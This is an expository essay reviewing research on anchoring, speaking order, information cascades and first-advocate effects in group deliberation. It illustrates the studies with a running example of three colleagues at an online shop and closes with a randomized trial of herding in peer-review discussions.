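Suppose the three colleagues at the online shop receive a form that asks whether more or less than 60 percent of customers give up at the checkout, and all three now lean towards a high figure. They could tell each other everything they know and still settle on a figure that is too high, so a chair who draws out what each person knows wouldn't help much. Asking them to write down their estimates before the discussion wouldn't help much either, because they have already read the form. The chair would need to collect the estimates before anyone saw the 60 percent figure.

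De Wilde and colleagues found two conditions that weakened the anchor's effect. One was process accountability, where people have to answer for how they reached a decision. The other was competition, where members want to outdo each other instead of working together.

Holding people accountable for their process is a promising remedy because a colleague who has to explain how she arrived at 55 percent can hardly justify it by saying that it was close to the number on the form. Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to try harder but no reason to examine their method, which may be why payment didn't weaken the effect of the wheel of fortune.

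Competition could work because a rival has a reason to challenge an estimate that a friendly colleague would let pass. But it is riskier, because competitors also have a reason to withhold useful information, which is a serious problem for a group that depends on one member's knowledge. For most meetings, asking people to justify their method seems better.

### Trusting everyone, one person or nobody

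Group members' own estimates can also act as anchors and weaken the influence of a number that someone else supplies, but only if members voice their estimates and others take them seriously. In *The effect of social network structure on group anchoring bias*, Palombi, Nonino and Borgatti (2024) therefore looked at whether members trusted each other's competence.

The researchers surveyed 264 students who had taken many of the same courses, and used the answers to put 124 of them into groups of four. In some groups, everyone trusted everyone. In others, only one member was trusted, and in the rest, nobody trusted anybody. The other 140 students worked alone. Everyone had nine minutes to answer six questions, such as what Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* had sold for. Before estimating, they had to say whether the answer was more or less than an anchor, which for the painting was either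 $10 million or $300 million.

Groups in which all members trusted each other showed less anchoring than groups that trusted one person or groups without trust. The last two kinds showed more anchoring than people working alone, so a group can do worse than its members would have done separately.

Palombi and colleagues had predicted this pattern. Without trust, people may keep their estimates to themselves or ignore the ones they hear. When everyone trusts the same person, her estimate tends to become the group's, and she has seen the same anchor as everybody else. She may even think less carefully than she would alone, because nobody will question her.

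The researchers didn't decide who trusted whom, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Students who all respect each other's competence may simply be more competent. The study also had only 31 groups, divided among three kinds.

Less anchoring doesn't always produce a better answer. When the question was Apple's revenue in 2015, the anchors were $3.25 million and $550 million, and the median guess without an anchor was $30 million. The true figure was about $234 billion, so a group that gave the high anchor as its answer would have been slightly closer than one that ignored it.

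### Guessing pennies in a network

*Experimental Evidence That Social Learning in Structured Information-Sharing Networks Corrects Anchoring Bias* (Isch and Centola, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,600 participants in 40 groups. The participants didn't have to agree on anything. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

Annenberg School for Communication's *Social Networks Outsmart Cognitive Biases* describes a task in which people saw a photo of 246 pennies, said whether there were more or fewer than an anchor number, and then guessed how many there were. Everyone could revise their guess, but only some could see their peers' guesses.

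| Anchor | Typical first guess | Shortfall from 246 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 61 |
| 118 | 141 | 105 |
| 353 | 200 | 46 |

Neither anchor was close to the truth, but people tended to guess too low, so the high anchor pushed their guesses in the right direction. Isch and Centola call the high anchor helpful and the low one harmful.

People in the networks reduced their errors by 22 percent. Those who had seen the low anchor moved away from it, while those who had seen the high anchor moved closer to it. People who revised alone didn't improve after either anchor, so a second look at the problem wasn't enough to reduce errors.

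Centola's explanation, that errors cancelled out when people exchanged guesses, can't fully explain the result. If everyone in a network has seen the number 118, most of them will guess too low, and errors in the same direction don't cancel. Mixing people with different anchors wouldn't explain the result either. People who had seen 353 would have met others whose typical guess was 141, so their guesses should have fallen, but they rose.

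One possibility is that the guesses were lopsided, since nobody can guess fewer than zero pennies but a few people may guess very high. With guesses of 100, 120, 140, 200 and 340, for example, the middle guess is 140 but the average is 180. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the middle guess rises to 160. Exchanging guesses would then make the typical guess more accurate when it starts too low and less accurate when it starts too high. Both anchors left the typical guess too low, so a general upward drift would look the same as a pull towards the truth. Testing an anchor high enough to make people overestimate would help to tell the two apart.

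In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) note that people generally underestimate large quantities, and that showing them randomly chosen estimates from others doesn't reduce this error. They reduced it by sharing biased estimates instead.

Isch and Centola attribute the improvement in their networks to "confidence in others". People who were confident in their own answers weren't necessarily more accurate, but those who were confident in their peers tended to be more accurate and took more part in the exchange. This makes sense if peers' guesses are, on the whole, better than one's own, because people who trust their peers will move further towards those guesses. It also fits Palombi's groups, where trust was associated with less anchoring when members spread it around, but not when they all trusted one person.

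### A thermometer that people doubted

In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) studied a bias that arose without anyone introducing it. They put 600 people into groups of four online and asked them to estimate the temperature of a room in each of 25 rounds. The temperature stayed the same for each group, and a thermometer showed it correctly in every round, so participants could have scored perfectly by copying the reading.

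People didn't copy the thermometer reading, or at least not entirely. The researchers had warned them that the thermometer could be noisy and hadn't told them the units. The readings ranged from 50 to 250, and the higher ones probably seemed absurd for a room. In the first round, before anyone had seen another person's estimate, the estimates averaged 14 to 18 degrees too low, depending on the condition. From the second round on, members also saw each other's previous estimates.

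Salahshour and colleagues call a person's first-round error her personal anchor. To find the group's shared anchor, they average the four errors, so that overestimates offset underestimates, and ignore whether the result is positive or negative. Here are two invented groups in a room at 200 degrees:

| First estimates | Errors | Average size of personal anchors | Shared anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
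| 160, 170, 180, 190 | −40, −30, −20, −10 | 25 | 25 |
| 160, 190, 210, 240 | −40, −10, +10, +40 | 25 | 0 |

Each group has a member who started 40 degrees too low. She would probably do worse in the first group, where everyone started too low. When the researchers put both anchors into one statistical model, the group's shared anchor predicted a person's later error more strongly than the person's own anchor did, with coefficients of 0.592 and 0.162.

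The shared anchor includes her own first estimate, however, so the comparison is slightly unfair. When the researchers used only the other three members' errors, these still predicted her later error, with a coefficient of 0.486, but they didn't reliably outweigh her own first error.

The room itself is another possible explanation. Everyone in a group saw the same reading, and people underestimated higher temperatures by more. First estimates rose by only about 0.8 degrees for each extra degree on the thermometer. Four people in a room at 240 degrees might all start too low and stay too low even if they never looked at each other's estimates. No participants worked alone throughout, so the experiment can't show how quickly people would have corrected themselves on their own.

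It does raise a doubt about the role of confidence in others. People who scored high on a questionnaire about their willingness to be influenced made smaller errors in the first round, when nobody could influence them. They may just have been more willing to believe the thermometer. Some of the accurate, trusting people in the penny experiment may likewise have been good at using any kind of information.

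### The same anchor or different ones

These results are easier to reconcile if one asks whether a group's members share an anchor. When a group averages its estimates, the error of the average is

error everyone shares + average of the individual errors

The individual errors tend to cancel as the group grows, but the shared error stays the same size. Suppose 20 percent of the shop's customers really give up at the checkout, and the three colleagues would have guessed 10, 20 and 30 percent. If reading the form leads each of them to add 15 points, they guess 25, 35 and 45, and the average rises from 20 to 35. They still disagree as much as before, so they can't tell from their conversation that they share an error. If the form had instead raised one guess by 15 points and lowered another by 15, the average would have stayed at 20.

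The best evidence that this matters comes from another part of the thermometer experiment, which randomly varied whether members shared an error. In about a third of the groups, members saw each other's estimates exactly. In the rest, the computer changed the estimates by up to five degrees. For some of these groups, it changed each estimate separately for each reader, so members saw different wrong numbers. For the others, it changed the estimate before storing it, so everyone who looked saw the same wrong number.

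Groups with shared errors spent 21.7 percent of the rounds clustered around a wrong temperature, compared with 10.0 percent for groups with separate errors. A round counted if the estimates were within about five degrees of each other, on average, and their mean was at least five degrees from the correct temperature. People in the two conditions were almost equally inclined to move towards their colleagues' estimates. The shared errors did more harm because they moved several people in the same direction at once.

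Groups that saw each other's exact estimates fell in between, at 16.2 percent, and didn't differ reliably from the groups with shared errors. Their early estimates were more biased than those of the groups with separate errors. Small private misunderstandings may have kept people revising when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

This explains much of what happened in the other experiments. Members of de Wilde's groups already leaned towards the anchor before the discussion, so combining their preferences couldn't remove the bias. Meub and Proeger's groups did better on factual questions, where one member's knowledge could outweigh the number all three had seen. In the CACHE experiment on the USS *Iowa*, teammates who began with the same theory grew more confident in it, while those who began with different theories grew less confident.

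The penny experiment fits less well, because people in the networks improved even though they seem to have shared an anchor. How they communicated may be part of the reason. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) compares open discussion with exchanging only numbers. Discussion sometimes improved estimates and sometimes made them worse, depending on how many people's estimates were on the same side of the group's average as the truth. The effect of exchanging only numbers depended on this very little, if at all.

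Suppose the colleagues at the shop guess 10, 15 and 50 percent, for an average of 25. A discussion will tend to move the group towards the two low guesses. That improves the estimate if the truth is 20 percent, but if it is 40 percent, the group moves away from the most accurate guess. The majority makes a shift in its direction more likely, but in any particular discussion the estimate of the most central person matters more, so an anchor that has influenced that person may influence the whole group.

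Someone who has to give a group a number might therefore do less harm by showing different members different numbers. But the benefit may be small, since the mixed teams in the CACHE experiment ended up no closer to a balanced view than people working alone.

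## Why reasonable listeners can give the first speaker too much weight

In most of these experiments, somebody planted the misleading number. But an early opinion can also gain too much influence in a group whose members are honest, attentive and willing to learn from each other, just because they speak one at a time and change their minds as they listen. Philosophers and economists have used mathematical models to work out how this happens, since in a model they can hold everyone's evidence constant and change only the speaking order.

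### Moving halfway

*Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) describes a group that has to agree on a number. In the simplest version, the members regard each other as peers, meaning equally reliable. They speak in a fixed order, and whenever someone states an opinion, every listener moves halfway towards it. They repeat the round until they agree.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe, the three colleagues at the online shop, are estimating the chance that the new checkout page caused the fall in sales. Ana thinks it is 80 percent, while Ben and Chloe each think 20 percent. They speak in alphabetical order.

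| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| After Ana says 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| After Ben says 50 | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| After Chloe says 50 | 57.5 | 50 | 50 |

Ben and Chloe both came in believing the figure was 20 percent, but each has moved to 50 by the time they speak, so nobody ever hears 20. In later rounds the three converge on about 54 percent, while the plain average of their opening opinions is 40.

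The final figure follows from the halfway rule. After a full round, each person's new opinion is

(4 × Ana's old opinion + 2 × Ben's + 1 × Chloe's + 1 × the person's own) / 8

For Ana, this is (320 + 40 + 20 + 80) / 8 = 57.5. Only the last term differs from person to person, and an opening opinion's share in that term shrinks to 1/64 after two rounds and 1/512 after three. What remains is the part they have in common, in which the three opening opinions count in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. As shares of the whole, these are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the group converges on

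4/7 × 80 + 2/7 × 20 + 1/7 × 20 ≈ 54.3

In a group of n peers, the same calculation gives the person who speaks in position i a share of

2^(n − i) / (2^n − 1)

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove only that the group reaches a consensus in which earlier speakers count for more than later ones. The exact shares can be calculated from their rule. In a group of ten, the first speaker's opinion counts for slightly more than half of the result, and the last speaker's for about a tenth of one percent.

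After Ana speaks first, her opinion makes up half of every listener's opinion. Her share stays at half however many people speak after her, because the listeners are then averaging opinions that are each half hers.

If Ana speaks second instead, the group converges on about 37 percent, and if she speaks last, on about 29. The three possible results average 40, so drawing lots for the speaking order would be fair to everyone over many meetings. It would not help in any single meeting, because none of the three orders produces 40.

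The first speaker's advantage is smaller if listeners move less. If each listener goes only a fifth of the way towards each speaker, the shares are about 41, 33 and 26 percent, and the group converges on 45. But agreement takes longer. One round under the halfway rule reduces everyone's distance from the eventual consensus to an eighth, while one round under the one-fifth rule reduces it only to about a half. A group that moves far enough to agree quickly therefore gives most of the weight to whoever spoke first.

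Real colleagues also differ in how much they know. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad ran simulations in which each listener classed herself and the speaker as high, medium or low in reliability. Listeners moved their opinions three quarters of the way towards those of a speaker one level above them, and a quarter of the way towards those of a speaker one level below. They fully adopted the opinion of a speaker two levels above them and ignored a speaker two levels below.

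The simulations measured how often the group's consensus was closest to the first speaker's opening opinion. The first speaker had an advantage even when everyone else was more reliable, for example when her reliability was 0.6 and theirs was 0.9. A highly reliable member had much less influence if she spoke in the middle or at the end. Sorting people into seven or ten levels of reliability instead of three reduced the advantage of a first speaker who was much less reliable than the others, but did not remove it.

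Hartmann and Rafiee Rad searched the literature and found no established evidence that real deliberations work this way, only anecdotes and some hints from research on company boards. Other researchers have since run a randomized trial of peer-review discussions.

### Speaking first or being influential

Rafiee Rad and colleagues looked for the same effect in groups that rank options instead of estimating a number. They simulated groups of 3 to 99 members. Each member started with a random ranking of three options and a random level of influence between 0 and 1, which determined how far everyone else moved when she spoke. After up to five rounds, the researchers worked out the group's ranking by majority vote and checked whose opening ranking was closest to it, counting ties.

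| | Closest to the outcome in groups of three | In large groups |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker | 54% | 35–37% |
| Most influential member | 63.6% | about 8% |
| Other members | 25.4% | about 8% |

In groups of three, being influential was better than speaking first. In groups of seven, the most influential member's figure was down to 32.2 percent, and in large groups she did no better than anyone else.

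Part of the reason is how the researchers assigned influence. In a group of three, random levels of influence would typically be about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so one person stands out. In a group of 99, the top two would be about 0.99 and 0.98, so the most influential member has almost no advantage over the next. But this can't be the whole explanation, because going from no influence to full influence brought the outcome only 1.9 percentage points closer to a member's opening ranking, on a scale where 100 is the greatest possible distance, compared with 21.7 points for speaking first.

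The benefit of speaking first depended heavily on the speaker's influence. Speaking first brought the outcome about 47 points closer to her ranking when she had full influence, but was a slight disadvantage when she had none. In groups of 23 or more, a first speaker who was also the most influential member, as a boss who opens a meeting would be, always got exactly the ranking she came in with.

The effect faded quickly for later speakers. In groups of 51, the first speaker's ranking was 21.7 points closer to the outcome than the last speaker's, the second speaker's was 10.5 points closer, the third's 4.8 and the fourth's 1.5. After that, position made no difference. Each figure is about half the previous one or less, much as in the calculation for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

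These results depend heavily on how willing people are to change their opinions. When the researchers limited influence to 0.5, so that nobody gave a speaker more weight than herself, speaking first brought the outcome only 4.7 points closer on the same measure. That was still five times the effect of being the most influential member, but the first speaker would sway a group of moderately stubborn people much less.

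Rafiee Rad and colleagues doubt that changing the speaking order in later rounds would help much, because whoever opens the second round has already moved towards the person who opened the first. Under the halfway rule, for example, Ana, Ben and Chloe converge on about 51 percent instead of 54 if they reverse their order from the second round on. The researchers expect that splitting the group into smaller ones, or having people wait before changing their minds, would help more, but they have not tested either.

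### Counting one opinion twice

Rafiee Rad and colleagues describe the members of their simulated groups as fully rational, meaning that they make no mistakes, have unlimited memory and attention, and change their rankings only as much as they must to move towards a speaker. The researchers take how far each member is willing to move as given, and call it neither rational nor irrational. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad more modestly describe their agents as boundedly rational.

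A careful listener would do better than either. When Ben says 50, Chloe treats it as a new opinion and weighs it equally with Ana's. But half of Ben's 50 came from Ana, whose opinion Chloe has already taken into account, so Chloe counts Ana twice. Likewise, when Ana hears Ben and moves only to 65, she counts her own opinion twice. Rafiee Rad and colleagues explain the effect similarly. Only the first announcement gives an opening opinion, and its influence compounds as later speakers announce opinions that already include it.

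Chloe could correct for this. If she knows that Ben moved halfway toward Ana's 80, she can work out that he started at 20. The average of 80, 20 and her own 20 is 40. In a real meeting she won't know exactly how far Ben has moved, but she knows he spoke after Ana, so she can give his partial agreement less weight than she would if he had spoken first. Ben can make this easier by saying, "I came in thinking 20 percent, and Ana has moved me to 50."

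Rafiee Rad and colleagues consider another way to avoid this problem, which is for people to wait until everyone has spoken before changing their minds. They find this unrealistic because people have limited attention and often don't notice social influence. That is a fair point about people, but an odd way to defend a claim about fully rational agents. Chloe also doesn't have to wait, because she can change her mind after every remark as long as she remembers where each opinion came from.

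The halfway rule is reasonable for a single conversation between two peers who formed their opinions separately, but it is a mistake to keep applying it through a chain of conversations. Giving three peers equal weight would mean a third each. Chloe could do this by moving halfway towards Ana's opening opinion, from 20 to 50, and then a third of the way towards Ben's, from 50 to 40.

Even 40 percent isn't necessarily the right answer. Suppose that all three would have said 50 percent before seeing any evidence, and that each then examined different evidence. Under Bayes' rule, they should multiply their odds instead of averaging their percentages. Ana's 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1, and Ben's and Chloe's 20 percent are odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the three gives 1 to 4, or 20 percent, because Ben's evidence cancels Ana's, leaving only Chloe's. With either method, the speaking order makes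 no difference to the result. The models therefore show that people who behave quite sensibly at each step can give the first speaker too much weight, but not that perfectly rational people would.

The same confusion can eventually favour people who speak late. In *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions*, Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018) simulated groups of three that met 100 times to estimate different quantities. After each meeting, members compared the error in their own initial estimate with the error in the first estimate each colleague had announced. They then gave more weight in future meetings to colleagues who had been more accurate than they were.

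Early speakers had more influence on the current discussion, but late speakers gained influence over the series of discussions. Someone who keeps quiet at first can improve her estimate by listening, and when she speaks, the others take the improved figure for her own work. In one of the researchers' examples, a member's initial estimate is well below the true value, but she hears from the others before announcing a figure very close to the true one, so her colleagues never learn how wrong she was at first.

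Because members overrated each other in this way, the groups did best when everyone discounted their colleagues' opinions somewhat. Equally skilled members did best when they moved only about a fifth of the way towards each speaker, but averaging the estimates they held before the discussion was still more accurate. In groups of mixed ability, discussion eventually became more accurate than the average, because members learned whom to follow. These results come from simulations, and the researchers present them as predictions for experiments to test.

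### When following is the right choice

Ana's colleagues could have avoided their mistake by keeping track of who had influenced whom. In an information cascade, a group can go wrong even though its members do keep track. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as a situation in which someone who has seen earlier people's choices does best to copy them, regardless of her own information.

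A long line of employees at the shop might have to say, one after another, whether the checkout page or the payment system is to blame. The two causes are equally likely at the start. Each employee has privately seen a different piece of evidence, which points to the real cause two times in three. Employees hear the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who still finds the two causes equally likely after weighing everything goes by her own evidence.

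The first employee says what her evidence suggests. The second does the same, because if his evidence conflicts with her verdict, the two cancel out and he goes by his own. If both have blamed the page, the third employee should blame it too, even if her evidence points to the payment system. She knows of two pieces of evidence that the page is to blame and one that it isn't, all equally reliable, so the probability that the page is to blame is two thirds.

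The fourth employee realizes that the third would have blamed the page whatever she had seen. He therefore learns nothing from her verdict and is in the same position she was, so he blames the page too, as does everyone after him. A hundred people may end up agreeing based on two pieces of evidence, even though none of them has counted any evidence twice and each has made the best choice available.

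The chance that the whole line goes wrong is easy to calculate. The first two employees are both right with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the next two start afresh. Among pairs who agree, then, one in five is wrong:

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

Bikhchandani and colleagues have people toss a coin when the case is evenly balanced, which raises this to two in seven because the second person's verdict no longer reliably reveals what he saw.

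A secret ballot would use the evidence much better. If five employees voted without hearing each other, the majority would be right 79 percent of the time, and with 11 voters, 88 percent. Even an endless line of people speaking in turn would never get past 80 percent, because once the cascade begins, people's answers no longer reveal their own evidence. Unlike Chloe, who could work out Ben's opening opinion, the fourth employee can't work out the third's evidence, because the third would have said the same thing either way.

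People in a cascade should therefore share their evidence as well as their verdicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model, in which people see only earlier choices, with one in which they can also see the evidence behind those choices. The two models give the same results until a cascade starts. After that, contrary evidence keeps accumulating if people can see it, and enough of it will eventually change their choices. An employee who says "I'd blame the page too, but I found complaints about declined cards" gives the next person evidence of another possible cause.

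A cascade is also easy to break, because sensible people know how little evidence it rests on. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, a public announcement slightly less informative than one person's private evidence can be enough to break it, however many people have already followed. Ana's group doesn't have this weakness, because its members have actually changed their minds and believe they did so after hearing three opinions.

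Bikhchandani and colleagues also examine what happens when one person knows more than the others. If the best-informed person chooses first, everyone follows her and nobody else's information has any effect. Everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first person had known slightly less than the others, because the second person would then have used his own evidence. Groups might therefore do best to let the least informed go first and the expert last, although they admit that this order is unlikely to come about by itself. For medicine, they suggest hiding the first opinion from the doctor who gives the second. The researchers who studied skin biopsies recommended the same thing thirty years later.

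They offer the routine removal of children's tonsils as a possible real case. In England in 1938, some regions performed the operation at half the national rate and others at three times the national rate, and investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. Doctors may well have copied each other without much evidence, but they also trained together and talked to each other, so the regional differences don't show that any doctor overrode her own evidence.

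Laboratory experiments give a clearer view because researchers know what each person has seen. In Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), participants each saw a private draw from one of two urns, then took turns publicly guessing which urn it came from, and earned money for being right. In most rounds where the early guesses made it rational to follow, participants did. Hung and Plott repeated the experiment in *Information Cascades* and extended it to groups with other incentives, including a reward for conformity.

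It is less certain that people follow for the reasons the theory gives. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) ran an experiment to distinguish Bayesian reasoning from simpler habits. They found little support for Bayesian reasoning, and the rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. Someone who trusts her own evidence too much will be wrong more often than necessary, but her choice shows the people behind her what she saw. A few such people would make a wrong cascade less likely.

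Most meetings are not pure cascades, because colleagues give reasons and can change their minds later. Watching what others do can also pool information efficiently, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of this research. The shop would come closest to a cascade if everyone at the table quickly named a cause in turn without giving a reason.

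### An anchor that helps in the long run

Anchoring can even improve a group's decisions, according to Tu and Goel (2026) in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*. They study a large population that settles a policy through a long series of negotiations. In each one, two people drawn at random revise the current policy, and the next pair starts from their revision. Anchoring here means that both people shift their demands towards the current policy before they bargain. It pulls them towards the latest decision and gives no special weight to whoever spoke first.

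Suppose the shop gives customers 80 days to return goods, and the two people chosen to revise the policy would prefer 20 and 40 days. Without anchoring, they agree on the middle of the three figures, 40 days. With an anchoring strength of 0.5, each of them moves halfway towards the current policy before bargaining, so they ask for 50 and 60 days. The middle figure is then 60, so the policy changes half as much as it would without anchoring.

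Tu and Goel judge a policy by its average distance from what people want. They prove that, in the long run, stronger anchoring never increases this distance. If people's wishes are spread evenly across the range, the average distance without anchoring is about 14 percent greater than under the best possible policy. With an anchoring strength of 0.5, the excess is between 4 and 6 percent, and it approaches zero as anchoring gets stronger. Anchoring helps here because two random people may have unusual wishes, and anchoring limits how far they can move the policy. For some populations, however, the long-run average stays about 21 percent above the best possible, no matter how strong the anchoring is.

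The drawback is that the starting point affects the policy for longer. With an anchoring strength of 0.9, two populations with identical wishes that started from opposite ends of the range would still be, on average, at least 35 percent of the range apart after ten rounds. A committee that meets a few times a year might never complete enough rounds for the starting point's influence to fade.

The starting point eventually fades because each new pair arrives with wishes that the earlier rounds haven't changed. But nobody new joins Ana, Ben and Chloe. Each of them moves towards the others in the first round, so another round only mixes opinions that already contain a large share of Ana's. Their question also has a factual answer. A returns policy is better if more people like it, but the checkout page either caused the fall in sales or it didn't, so a result close to everyone's opinion could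 still be wrong.

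## Whether groups follow the first person to take a position

In models of speaking order, the first speaker influences everyone who speaks later. In real meetings, though, the first speaker often doesn't take a position. At the online shop, Ana might spend ten minutes asking what everybody knows about the fall in sales before Ben says, "I think we should go back to the old checkout page." Ben is then the first advocate, meaning the first member to argue openly for a particular decision, even though Ana spoke first. Psychologists were studying first advocates by the 1980s, and their early results suggested that groups tend to follow them.

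### A proposal that predicts the decision

McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel (1987) studied groups making decisions about risk and surveyed the members' opinions before the discussion. According to Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, the first solution a member proposed predicted the group's decision better than all the members' survey answers combined. The first person to propose a solution therefore seems to have had a lot of influence on the group.

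But a proposal can predict a decision without causing it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all come to the meeting blaming the checkout page for a fall in sales. Chloe mentions the complaints about declined cards, Ana remembers that sales also fell in the phone app, and all three privately come to suspect the payment system. Ben says so first, and the others agree. His proposal predicts the decision, while a survey from before the meeting predicts the wrong one. Yet Ana or Chloe would have proposed the same thing if Ben hadn't, so his speaking first didn't change the decision.

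The first advocates in this study also decided for themselves to go first. Besides knowing more, people who volunteer a proposal early may be more assertive or energetic than their colleagues, and they would probably sway a group no matter when they spoke.

### Status, in person and by e-mail

Self-selection matters even more when one member is senior to the rest. Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991), in *The Equalization Phenomenon*, studied groups with one high-status member and three low-status ones. Each group made some decisions face to face and comparable ones by e-mail. The researchers also varied whether the high-status member's expertise was relevant to the decision.

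In face-to-face groups, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first to advocate a position, and first advocates had more influence than later ones. These inequalities were pronounced only when the high-status member's expertise was relevant, so some of that member's influence may have been deserved. The face-to-face results can't separate the effects of expertise, rank and advocating first, because the same person tended to have all three advantages.

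Members took part more equally by e-mail. To the researchers' surprise, low-status members also shared the role of first advocate, and influence became more equal too. One would expect this if going first gives people influence. But e-mail also made it harder for the high-status member to dominate the rest of the discussion, which could have evened out influence by itself.

Going first may also have less influence when a group works by e-mail. *Challenges in Virtual Collaboration*, a 2004 review by the research organization RAND, describes a study in which groups of four that met in person started by analysing their problem, while groups using e-mail often started by proposing a solution. In some e-mail groups, all four members proposed a solution before hearing what anyone else thought, so the first proposal can hardly have influenced the other three. In face-to-face groups, by contrast,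 later speakers were more likely to agree with earlier proposals than to disagree.

Groups communicating by computer were more equal, but RAND reports that they generally take longer and have more trouble reaching a consensus. Dubrovsky's groups made 102 uninhibited remarks by e-mail before they agreed, compared with 12 in person. Most of these remarks were angry, and they usually attacked a member for not going along with the majority. A junior colleague who escapes pressure from her boss by using e-mail may therefore still be pressured by the rest of the group.

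Other researchers have also found more equal influence by e-mail and in electronic chat, but some haven't. Weisband, Schneider and Connolly expected it in three-person groups but didn't find it in *Participation Equality and Influence* (1993). They suspect that members who knew each other's status relied on it more in forming impressions because they had so little else to go on. In the three experiments of their *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information* (1995), status differences also persisted, both in person and by computer. If everyone at the shop knows which e-mail came from the boss, using e-mail may not do much to reduce her influence.

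### Drawing lots for the first proposal

Weisband (1992), in *Group discussion and first advocacy effects*, addressed self-selection more directly. Her groups met in person or by computer, and the first person to propose a solution was a volunteer in some groups and was chosen at random in others. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) report, in a preprint of their own trial, that her randomly chosen first proposers had much less influence than the volunteers.

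Everyone in Weisband's groups knew before the discussion began that the first advocate had been chosen at random, so the study doesn't establish that first advocates' influence comes mostly from the kind of person who volunteers. A colleague who speaks up unprompted seems to have something worth saying. Listeners could sensibly give less weight to a proposal from someone picked at random, even if she was just as assertive and well informed as a volunteer. A better test would assign the first advocate without telling the rest of the group.

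Weisband also found that timing mattered. First advocates influenced the group when they spoke up after a general discussion, once they had some idea of the others' opinions but before anyone had made a concrete proposal. This complicates Maier's advice to discuss the problem before proposing solutions, because following it may create those same conditions.

Following the first proposal could be harmless, because someone who has listened for ten minutes can propose what the group already wants, as Ben did when he named the payment system. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that this would count as influence under Weisband's definition, which only requires the first proposal to predict the decision better than members' average opinion beforehand. But an advocate who knows what her colleagues will accept can present her own favourite in terms that appeal to them. If the group then starts praising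 it, the proposal may gain an early lead of the kind that Maier and Hoffman measured with their valence index. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to ask members for their private opinions before the meeting and again just before the first proposal.

### Asking an enthusiast or a critic to begin

Stelmakh and colleagues ran a much larger test in which the groups had real decisions to make. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received more than 5,000 papers in 2020. Typically, three or four reviewers each reviewed a paper and gave it an overall score from 1 to 6. After the authors replied, the reviewers could read each other's reviews and discuss the paper in writing over several days, without seeing each other's names. An area chair, who knew the reviewers' identities, oversaw the discussion and could start it in any way.

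Some area chairs might ask the harshest reviewer to begin, and others the most senior or the most enthusiastic. If reviewers follow whoever begins, a paper's acceptance depends partly on whom its area chair tends to pick. The researchers called this possible behavior herding, which means following earlier choices instead of acting on one's own information.

In several earlier studies, separate groups of reviewers discussed the same submissions. Members of each group agreed more after talking, but the different groups agreed no more with each other than before, and often less. If discussion had led each group to the right answer, the groups should have moved closer together. Something else was producing the agreement within groups, and the opening message was a plausible cause.

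The researchers first selected borderline papers, which they defined as those with an average score between 2.7 and 4.5, at least one score of 3 or less, and at least one of 4 or more. To avoid overloading reviewers, they asked each one to open at most one discussion and contribute to at most one other. This left 1,544 papers and 2,797 reviewers. They then randomly divided the papers into two groups, subject to the limit on requests. They e-mailed the reviewer who had given the highest score to ask them to start the discussion for 755 papers, and the reviewer who had given the lowest score for the other 789.

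Many reviewers never join the discussion. At another machine-learning conference in 2016, reviewers posted a message in only 30 percent of cases. If the researchers had asked only one reviewer per paper to start the discussion, they would have brought extra enthusiasts into one set of discussions and extra critics into the other, so a difference in acceptance rates might have reflected who took part instead of who began. The researchers therefore also asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to contribute later, whether or not the first had replied.

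The experimenters opened the discussion pages two days before telling the other reviewers, which gave those asked to begin a head start. They sent the same number of reminders to people they had asked to begin and people they had asked to contribute. The requests appeared to be routine messages from the conference's program chairs, and nobody learned about the experiment until the reviewing was over. Someone who had agreed to start therefore looked like a volunteer to the other reviewers, whereas Weisband's random choice had lacked this appearance of volunteering.

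### What happened to the papers

The requests worked well enough to make a fair test, and the two sets of discussions were otherwise very similar. In each set, 97 percent of the papers had some discussion, with about three participants and a little over four messages per paper. The most positive reviewer took part for 79 percent of the papers in both sets, and the most negative took part for 87 percent in one set and 84 percent in the other.

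| | Most positive reviewer asked to begin | Most negative reviewer asked to begin |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive reviewer did begin | 53% | 9% |
| Most negative reviewer did begin | 15% | 59% |
| Average initial score from the opener | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in the opener's score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Change in the average score from all reviewers | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

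A reviewer opened the discussion for about three quarters of the papers; for the rest, an area chair began it or nobody did. The openers' average initial score differed by 1.27 points on a six-point scale depending on whether an enthusiast was supposed to begin. If the other reviewers had followed the opener, more papers should have been accepted when an enthusiast was supposed to begin. The acceptance rate for those papers was 4 percentage points lower, with a 95 percent interval from 8 points lower to 1 point higher. Stelmakh and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of herding.

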